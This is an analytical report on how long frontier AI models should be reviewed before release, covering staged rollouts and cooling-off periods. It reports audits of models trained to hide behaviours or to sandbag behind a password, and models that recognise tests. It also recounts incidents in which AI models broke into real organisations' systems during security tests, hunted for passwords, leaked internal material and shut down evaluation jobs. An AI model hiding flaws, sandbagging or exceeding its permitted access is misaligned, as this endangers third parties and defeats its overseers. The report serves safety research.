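People who search for flaws follow a suspicion, build a test for it and drop it if nothing comes of it, rather than sampling conversations at random. A simple model assumes that every hidden flaw has the same chance, λ, of being found on any day. The share still hidden after T days is then e^(−λT). With an illustrative λ of 0.05, 70% of the flaws remain after 7 days, 22% after 30 and 1% after 90. At this rate, extending a review from one week to a month is very valuable because reviewers find another 48% of the flaws, and extending it to three months lets them find most of the rest.

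However, some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half are easy (λ = 0.1) and half are hard (λ = 0.005).

| Length of search | Still hidden, all flaws alike | Still hidden, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70% | 73% |
| 30 days | 22% | 46% |
| 90 days | 1% | 32% |

After a week the two cases look almost the same, so reviewers cannot tell from their early findings which one they are in. After three months, almost a third of the flaws remain undiscovered in the mixed case, compared with 1% in the other. When reviewers stop finding new flaws, they may therefore have found nearly all of them or only the half that is easy to find.

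The mixed case is closer to what researchers have seen in experiments. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model within a fixed limit on text and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

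With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual conversation format. Success rates varied widely between flaws. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If every run had the same independent chance of success, two runs would give at least a 95% chance of finding the animal-welfare behaviour, while the tendency to defer would require ten.

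Adding a tool changed which flaws were hard to find. When the agent could also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the deference in 41 runs instead of 17, but the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 instead of 60. So λ depends on the method as well as the flaw, and reviewers who have spent two weeks on one method may gain more by switching to another than by continuing for two more weeks.

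Success also depends on how the model acquired the flaw. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. A developer rarely knows how an accidental flaw arose, so it cannot tell which result applies to its own model. The scoring is also generous, because a real reviewer with ten suspicions has no answer key and would need more time to work out which, if any, is correct.

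### An audit against the clock

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave human experts a deadline to find models that were sandbagging, which means concealing their true abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. At UK AISI, one team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues took the idea from an earlier blind auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), and added the decoys so that false alarms would count against the investigators.

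The investigators had 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people, and could prepare their methods beforehand. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three sound models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. They found the sandbagger they had missed because it improved sharply after they trained it on a single correct answer. More time alone would probably not have been enough, since they had already spent twice as long without being able to train the models.

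After the game, the researchers tried further methods with no deadline and already knowing the answers, but found no strong evidence that these methods would have won the game. One team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a success rate, and a model built to deceive may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident. Still, the false alarms suggest that a longer search may not settle a doubt, because investigators who cannot distinguish a harmless quirk from a dangerous one will also find more quirks if they have more days.

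### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would with customers. In the extreme case, its rate of misbehaviour is zero under test and well above zero in use. The rule of three then gives a correct bound on the rate under test, but not on the rate in use, and running more of the same tests makes the testers more confident without correcting the error.

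Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far more often in traditional tests. But the figures include only signs that a model writes down, so they would not include a model that recognised a test without writing about it.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test, which can be just as dangerous. In the security tests that went wrong at Anthropic, the prompt told the models they had no internet access. When they reached the real internet, they mostly treated it as part of the exercise and attacked it.

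### From act to discovery in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how long a serious fault can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. A model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible, and three Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which dated from January but did not come to light until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and that Google disclosed this in September, after an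 inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

| Incidents | Act | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure | From act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| Google | May | No date in KTVU's account | 18 September | Unknown, at most about 20 weeks |

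Anthropic's lags are longer than a 30-day review, and the fourth is longer than the 90 days in the draft American order. But most of the lag passed before anyone was looking. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic generally had automated systems review only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact.

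A sample of runs can easily miss rare incidents. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about 1 in 23,500. A random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% chance of including an incident that happened in a single run.

The July search was incomplete as well, because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

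The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The evidence was therefore in the company's own records before the release, but nobody read it for at least six months. A longer review would have helped only if someone had used the time to read those transcripts.

The behaviour was common under the right conditions. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package during one of the incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two such runs before release would have had a 96% chance of exposing the behaviour. Two newer models did the same in about 30% of runs, so testers would need nine runs for the same chance. Anthropic's pre-release audits missed the behaviour because the company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution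 and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. More runs of the old tests would not have replaced such an exercise, though it is easier to design after the incident.

Victims do not reliably detect intrusions either. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. According to KTVU, Hugging Face did detect its break-in, about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. But Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it probably watches its systems more closely than most companies do.

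After a developer finds an incident, it still has to understand it. On 30 July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By 9 September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It no longer took those statements at face value, and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic reached that conclusion almost seven weeks after the discovery, and METR's independent investigation was to take at least another eight. At that pace, a 30-day review that found the transcripts on its first day would have ended while the company still believed the milder explanation.

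## What waiting costs, and release in stages

Each extra day of review usually finds fewer flaws than the day before, while the daily loss from holding the model back stays about the same or rises. At some point, another day of review is no longer worth the delay. A simple formula gives that point, but nobody knows its inputs well.

### The best length of a wait

Suppose delay costs c a day, the model has a serious flaw with probability p, and the flaw causes harm H if the company releases the model without finding it. If the flaw is still hidden after T days with probability e^(−λT), as in the simple search model, the total expected cost is

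cT + pHe^(−λT)

Each day of waiting adds c to the first term and takes about λpHe^(−λT) off the second. Waiting pays until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

T* = (1/λ) ln(λpH/c)

If λpH is less than c, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

Setting c to 1 expresses all harm in days of delay, so H = 1,000 means a flaw as bad as withholding the model for 1,000 days. The table uses p = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

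| Harm H | Best wait | Expected cost with the best wait | With no wait | With a fixed 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 32 days | 52 | 100 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 78 days | 98 | 1,000 | 253 |

A 30-day rule is nearly ideal when H is 1,000, but it is longer than needed for the mildest flaw and far too short for the worst one.

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold rise in the harm H always adds 46 days. A tenfold rise in p has the same effect, and a tenfold rise in c subtracts 46 days. Errors in the inputs therefore change the answer fairly little, but an estimate of H for a new kind of flaw could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which changes the answer by about three months.

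With H at 1,000, the best wait is longest, at 37 days, when the discovery rate λ is about 0.027. At λ = 0.2, reviewers should stop after 15 days because they have found nearly everything. At 0.01 or below, the best wait is zero because reviewers find too little to justify even one day. The model would still carry an expected harm of 100, so a best wait of zero isn't a reason to release it. The formula only compares release dates and leaves out the options of never releasing the model or building better tests first.

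The best wait also depends on whether some flaws are harder to find than others. If half have a discovery rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.005, the best wait for H = 1,000 falls from 32 days to 19, because the hard flaws are not worth waiting for. For H = 10,000, it is worth waiting for the hard flaws, and the best wait rises from 78 days to 183. Early findings look much the same whether or not there are hard flaws, so reviewers can't work out the best wait at the start.

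The formula treats all the harm as unavoidable once the model is out. If the company could notice the flaw in use and withdraw the model in time to prevent 90% of the harm, H would shrink to a tenth and the best wait would be 46 days shorter. A developer that publishes open weights can't withdraw them, so this reduction doesn't apply. The formula also leaves out rivals. If another company releases an equally dangerous model during the wait, waiting prevents less harm, and the cost of delay may rise as customers leave.

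The formula is least suited to irreversible disasters. At the best wait, the remaining expected harm is always c/λ, here 20 days' worth of delay. If H is ten million, the best wait is 216 days, after which the chance that the flaw is present and still hidden is about 2 in a million. If the harm is permanent and very large, people may reasonably refuse even that chance, regardless of the expected harm.

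### Four costs of delay

The most direct loss from waiting is the benefit users would have gotten from the new model. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites several studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience. But people can usually keep using the previous model during a delay, so the daily loss is only the difference between the two models. That difference is probably small for most office work. It could be large if only the new model can do something valuable, such as speed up the search for a drug, though a company could give drug researchers early access.

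The first weeks of delay may do little harm. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thezvi considers them "mostly 'free'" because other preparations take that time anyway and many releases feel rushed, but he thinks delay becomes dangerous after that. This is a commentator's judgment, not a measurement, but if he is right, c starts near zero and rises, which favours a short review of almost every frontier model and counts against a long one.

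The company's own loss is also a poor measure of c, because the public loses little when revenue moves to a competitor. The company will therefore tend to overestimate the cost of waiting, and to underestimate H if other people suffer most of the harm.

Withholding a model can also hurt people who defend computer systems. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that it delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, but a small hospital probably can't. In his mathematical model, withholding gives attackers better access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. With his starting values, the average search takes about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders, but he chose these values for illustration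 and nobody has measured them.

The same model can support withholding. If attackers would need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders only eight months, then after one year immediate release has added 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders. Release also helps opportunists, who have neither the money nor the skill to look for a substitute. Commey ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanent control of access was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32% with wider ones, so the model is better for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

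In one concrete case, providers' safeguards kept defenders from using commercial AI models. Hugging Face staff investigating a July 2026 break-in at the company wanted help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Since a late release was not the obstacle, the case supports special access for defenders more than it supports shorter reviews.

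The third drawback of waiting is that rivals catch up. When the American government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by thezvi, estimated that Chinese models were about nine months behind American ones. He expected them to start closing the gap if every American release were slow. thezvi replied that a two-month delay would leave a lead of seven months, and that development inside the companies would continue at the same speed. The lead in released models would therefore shrink once, by the length of the delay, rather than with each new model.

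But the lead may be shorter than nine months. Commey cites July 2026 tests by UK AISI in which the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. A 90-day review would use most of a four-month lead, while a 30-day review would use about a quarter. The lag figures come from hacking tests and compare release dates, so they do not measure how long a particular attacker needs to put a substitute to use.

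Finally, waiting creates a gap between the models companies use internally and the ones the public has. Curran predicted that this gap would steadily widen. If each model waits 60 days, though, the public is always 60 days behind. The gap widens only if reviews get longer, models queue for review, or progress speeds up so that 60 days brings a larger jump in capability. Even with a constant gap, outside researchers study older models than the ones that matter most, and a company's staff can use abilities that nobody else can check or defend against. Shortening the review before release would help, but so would letting outsiders study the internal model.

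### Learning by waiting or by use

Economists have studied the broader question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers depend mostly on how people discover the harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns whether a new technology will cause a disaster as time passes, at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capability. In the paper's worked example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

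The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage and its largest benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them.

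The decades in this example are not a forecast, because the new technology starts with no advantage over the old one, and that alone delays adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early use may help people learn, or may increase the risk.

Gans makes the opposite assumption, that only real use reveals harm. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people who adopt it. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Without any chance to learn, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. With learning, and with the second period counting for 0.9 of the first, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 39%. At 30%, for instance, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, because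 it stops if the technology proves harmful. (The condition in the paper's January 2024 version has a minus sign where its own payoffs require a plus, and would put the limit at 61%.)

This argument for speed depends on being able to stop. Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects the technology to be good should hold back somewhat, while one who expects it to be bad may still try it on a small scale to learn about it. The argument no longer applies if a laboratory can discover the harm without any public use.

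Each assumption holds for some AI harms. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability before it has any customers, but they can't measure how it changes schools until schools use it. Gans probably overestimates how reliably use reveals harm, since full adoption in his model always reveals it within one period. No one noticed the break-in that Anthropic's model committed in January 2026 in the company's own records until August.

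Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping scale and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster.

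The rule works even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows, because the company is free to go slower than the cap allows. A company that wants to expand more than the public does will stay below the cap only if it sees enough value in waiting for possible bad news, and in that case the public benefits from its caution too. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result, which combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation. Neither result determines how large the steps should be, but a staged release is close to a moving cap on scale.

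### Steps, checks and rollback

For each step of a staged release, the developer has to decide how many people get the model, which functions they can use, the minimum time the step lasts, what to measure, and who may stop the rollout. The developer also has to keep the old model running so that it can return users to that model if something goes wrong. Returning users to the old model is called *rollback*.

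Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, and its new model has the fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If the developer gives the model to 1% of users for a week, those users will have 700,000 conversations and encounter the fault about seven times. If the developer recognises one case in ten, it has an even chance of noticing the fault that week. In a second week with 10% of users, there will be about 70 more cases, and the developer will almost certainly notice. The two weeks will produce about 77 cases in total, compared with 1,400 if all users had the model for both weeks.

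Even the first step, a release to 1% of users, produces 300,000 conversations in three days, while testers running 10,000 a day would need 30 days. But real people suffer the failures. That may be acceptable for wrong answers or rude replies, but not for working instructions for a biological weapon, where seven cases in the first week could be a disaster. For that kind of harm, developers have to rely on tests and safeguards before the first step.

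Developers can also stage a release by limiting what they hand over at each step. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in successively larger versions in 2019, and Commey counts 264 days from the announcement to the publication of the largest version's weights. OpenAI could have stopped between steps, but it couldn't take back the smaller versions. The Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, which left very little time to learn from users before an irreversible step.

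In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that American law require developers to release models in stages, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. He also wants every decision to block or release a model to have a time limit and to be as reversible as possible. A time limit addresses his worry that government review could become as slow as drug approval, but it requires a default rule for what happens when the time runs out, and Sexton doesn't give one.

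### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, before any public release, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners, who used it to look for security flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws with it, roughly ten times as many as with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The paper also cites UK AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in.

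Holding such a model back from everyone would have left those flaws in Firefox for longer. Releasing it to everyone would have given attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. Landolt and colleagues explain why this would have favored attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or reconstruct the flaw from a published patch.

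They model the race in weekly rounds, with a certain chance of completing each step in a week. For a single flaw, the average times follow from their estimates:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working attack | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26) | 10 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1) |
| Defender only (attacker uses Opus 4.6) | 12 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14) | 10 weeks |

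The head start changes who usually finishes first. Users still need time to install the patch, and full coverage takes about nine weeks in the model, so defenders benefit from a longer lead than the table suggests.

When both sides compete over two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers attacks from 0.34 per round under immediate public release to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. The cost of delay is also a guess, because Landolt and colleagues had no data on it and chose a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. The weekly chances come from a language model that played five kinds of security expert. Some head start was the best choice in 95% of runs that varied those estimates, so the results support giving defenders a head start more strongly than they support any particular length.

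It also assumes that attackers get nothing better during the window. Commey drops that assumption. If defenders put protection in place at an average rate of d times a year, and attackers find a substitute at a rate of a, the chance that protection comes first within a window of T years is

d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)T))

With his illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a 168-day window succeeds 58% of the time. If attackers need only four months on average (a = 3), the same window succeeds 42% of the time, and even an endless window would succeed only 45% of the time. In that case, helping defenders install patches faster would achieve more than extending the window.

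The 271 fixes are good evidence that early access helped one capable organisation. They don't show how many of those flaws attackers would have found, or how much the same access would have helped a small software project with two volunteers. The partners were also looking for flaws in their own software, so the programme wasn't mainly a test of how Mythos Preview behaves.

### Checking more than once

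Repeated checks during a staged release raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer compares the new model's rate of harmful answers with the old model's and stops the rollout if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the two models are equally safe, one check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the developer checks five times as equal batches of data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

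If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, five checks on separate data have a 23% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95^5). The chance is lower when each check includes all the earlier data, because the results are correlated. Ten such checks have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong.

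Medical researchers face the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. They use *stopping boundaries*, which require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Pocock's boundary applies the same standard every time. With five looks, researchers stop only if chance would produce a difference that large less than about 1.6% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is strictest at first, at about 0.0005%, and relaxes to about 4.1% by the fifth look. *Alpha spending*, a related method, divides up the permitted 5% as data accumulate, so researchers don't have to fix the number of looks in advance. This would suit AI companies, whose rollouts rarely follow the original schedule.

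The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a poor choice for detecting harm because it makes stopping hardest at the beginning, when few people have the model and stopping would prevent the most damage. Pocock's boundary is better, and a developer may sensibly accept more than 5% false alarms. If a false alarm delays the release by ten days, raising the chance of one from 5% to 14% adds about 0.9 days of delay on average, far less than an expected harm of 100 days. The stronger reason to correct for repeated checks is that staff who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

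A staged release with stopping boundaries can still miss a harm if a step produces too little data or if the people in it don't use the model in the ways that cause the harm.

### What trusted users will not reveal

The first users in a staged release are often companies and researchers the developer trusts. They are skilled and report problems clearly, but they differ from the public in ways that hide certain harms.

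The clearest example is deliberate misuse. Trusted partners don't want to run frauds or build weapons, and would risk losing access if they did. A month without misuse by them is therefore almost no evidence of how well the safeguards withstand hostile users. To test that, the developer has to rely on red teaming or watch for attacks once strangers have access.

Small groups also produce too little data to show rare faults. If 50 organisations hold 1,000 conversations a day between them, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about once in 100 days. Some faults affect people outside the group, such as children, people in a mental health crisis, or speakers of languages that none of the partners use. Early access also tends to end before slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, become visible.

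Other harms exist only at scale. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Researchers who study a hundred students using a model to write essays can learn something about those students, but not what happens when every student has the model and schools change their exams in response. Testing with a few partners likewise can't show how millions of AI agents from different customers will affect one another.

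Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends a popular alternative to pausing, which is to run small-scale experiments that identify harm while there is still time to limit the damage. These experiments work for harms to individual users, but much less well for effects on a whole school system or labour market. Developers can get closer to measuring these wider effects by adding ordinary users at random after the trusted partners, or by opening the model in some regions before others. The people still waiting then serve as a comparison group, provided the developer leaves enough time between steps for a difference to appear.

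## Cooling-off periods

A reviewer who wants to extend a review usually has to give a reason, such as a bad test result. If the concern turns out to be unfounded, the reviewer has cost the company weeks of sales. A cooling-off period avoids this problem because every model the rule covers has to wait. Nobody has to justify the delay or take the blame for it, and investors can't read it as a sign of trouble.

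The drawback of a cooling-off period is that it delays sound models as long as flawed ones. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw. A 14-day wait for all ten adds 140 days of delay. A trigger that imposed the same wait on 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones would add only about 21 days on average, but it would miss the flawed model 40% of the time. A compulsory wait always gives researchers time to examine the flawed model, though they may still not find the flaw. It therefore makes most sense where delay does little harm and warning signs are unreliable.

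People propose cooling-off periods for three purposes. The wait can give researchers time to study a new model and managers time to reconsider a hasty decision. It can also limit how quickly one model helps to build the next, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

### One day before internal use

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the system card. Anthropic described the model as a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many tests. During the review, it kept the first usable version out of internal tools in which the model could act on its own, such as the coding agent Claude Code. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February.

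Since the model had to pass, this was closer to a very short review window than to a pure cooling-off period. It was meant to protect Anthropic's own systems, and the model's behavior gave the company reason to worry about them. jc-aiwiki lists incidents in which the model searched running programs for passwords, posted internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes, and shut down every evaluation job when asked to end one.

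A one-day review will usually catch only fairly common faults. If testers run 10,000 independent conversations in 24 hours, they have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs about once in 3,300 conversations, and a lower chance of seeing a rarer one. They can find rarer faults by guessing which situations trigger them, but they have little time to set those situations up.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review before internal deployment, so the practice seems to have continued after Mythos Preview. The report also lists as a limitation that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. This is a good argument for a wait that doesn't depend on a warning sign, because researchers may not know from the previous model what to look for in the new one.

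### From 14 days to 90

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using each new model that "advances the frontier" for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety and security work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). The 14-day wait is separate from the six-week training delay.

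Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he acknowledges it is much shorter than the one he wants from Congress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. Amodei thinks even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

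The legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would apply only to a much more capable model and would exempt safety work. Diario TI and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article with industry reactions, both report that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The initial period would not require an agency decision. As Tech Trenches points out, Amodei names no bill, sponsor or congressional committee for the idea.

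The two waits would also cover different models. A model can advance the frontier without being "much more capable" than the last one, so a company could release a series of modest improvements that never trigger the legal wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. They would also have to define the end of training, because if the wait starts only then, a company could use an unfinished checkpoint for research while training continues.

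Whether 14 or 90 days is a long time depends on how long a company takes to get from one generation to the next:

| Wait | Share of a 3-month cycle | Share of a 6-month cycle | Share of a 12-month cycle | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 8% | 4% | 26 |
| 60 days | 66% | 33% | 16% | 6 |
| 90 days | 99% | 49% | 25% | 4 |

The last column gives an upper limit rather than a forecast. It assumes that every model must complete its wait before it helps build the next one, and that building then takes no time.

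Companies release models more often than they produce new generations. If every release started a 60-day wait, the wait would be longer than the median gap of 49 days between releases that R&D World reported. At that pace, a company's newest model would never be available for capabilities research.

Sixty days is much better than 14 for studying a model, but 90 is only slightly better than 60. In the simple search model with a discovery rate of 0.05 a day, researchers find 50% of the flaws in 14 days, 95% in 60 and 99% in 90. If half the flaws are easy to find and half are hard, as in the earlier example, they find 41%, 63% and 68%. Anthropic took almost seven weeks to revise its first explanation of its models' break-ins, which is longer than its own waiting period but shorter than the legal one would be.

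### How much the wait slows research

Researchers don't stop work during a cooling-off period, because they can still use the previous model. The delay to the next generation is therefore shorter than the wait. Suppose the new model lets them work s times as fast as the old one. If they have to wait w days before using it, they lose

w(1 − 1/s)

days compared with using it at once. (This assumes that the research takes longer than the wait.)

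| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The first row is probably closest to present conditions. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic released several models in that period, so the gain from any single model was presumably smaller. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well.

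If these figures are roughly right, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its next model by only a few days, and the legal wait would delay it by a couple of weeks. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which engineers lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the reaction. The formula supports the comparison, because the wait causes little delay while humans do most of the research and much more once a new model could greatly speed up the building of its successor.

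A control rod limits the whole reaction, but a cooling-off period limits only the number of steps, not their size. A company that can take four steps a year has a reason to make each one larger, for example by using more computing power. Larger steps would make the wait less useful for study, since each new model would differ more from the last. The adjustable cap on scale that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend would limit both the number of steps and their size, and in their model no other rule offers the same guarantee without tempting the regulator to abandon it later. A fixed 90-day wait does not adapt to new evidence. If an agency can extend the wait, new evidence can make it longer but not shorter. Amodei would add a separate power to block models based on a capability threshold.

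### Waiting periods for guns and purchases

Many American states make buyers wait several days for a handgun. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared states before and after they changed these laws, using data from 1970 to 2014. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7 to 11%, though the suicide estimate depended more on the choice of statistical model.

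Part of their evidence came from the Brady Act, a federal law that temporarily required a waiting period in some states from 1994. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000), an earlier study of the same law, found no detectable effect on homicide, though gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. A benefit from waiting periods is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

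A wait can prevent a shooting because anger and despair often pass within days, but a company's reasons for using its new model don't, since the model is just as useful on day 15 as on day one. The gun studies therefore do little to support the AI proposal. They would be more relevant if the decision to use a model came from excitement in the days after training, or if staff were too tired at the end of a long project to judge the risks.

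Consumer law uses a weaker kind of cooling-off period. Under a federal rule, Americans can cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed businesses that must offer such rights and found that customers rarely use them. Low use does not by itself prove that the rule fails, because most customers may be satisfied, or they may not read the notice.

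Anthropic's rule combines a mandatory wait, like the one gun buyers face, with a chance to object, like a consumer's right to cancel a purchase. The 14-day delay is automatic, but afterwards the model joins capabilities research unless someone objects. Sovern's results suggest that few people will object. Anthropic could instead require a named person to read the findings and give written approval before the model is used in that research. That person would be responsible for the decision to go ahead, and nobody would have to justify the initial 14-day delay.

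### Idle time and relabelled research

A cooling-off period gives researchers time to study a model but doesn't ensure that they do. If the staff who understand the model are busy preparing a launch, the company may learn little more in 90 days than in 14. The exemption for safety work helps, because researchers who study a model's behaviour need to be able to run it. A law could also require the company to publish what it tested during the wait and how many people did the work. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the company used the time to study the model.

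The exemption also creates the easiest way around the rule. A team may use a new model to find faults in training data so that the next model behaves better, and the same corrections may make the next model more capable. A tool that helps researchers check code for security flaws can also speed up the code that trains models. Some of this work improves both safety and capability, so a company can truthfully call it safety research, and it has more reason to do so when the wait is longer.

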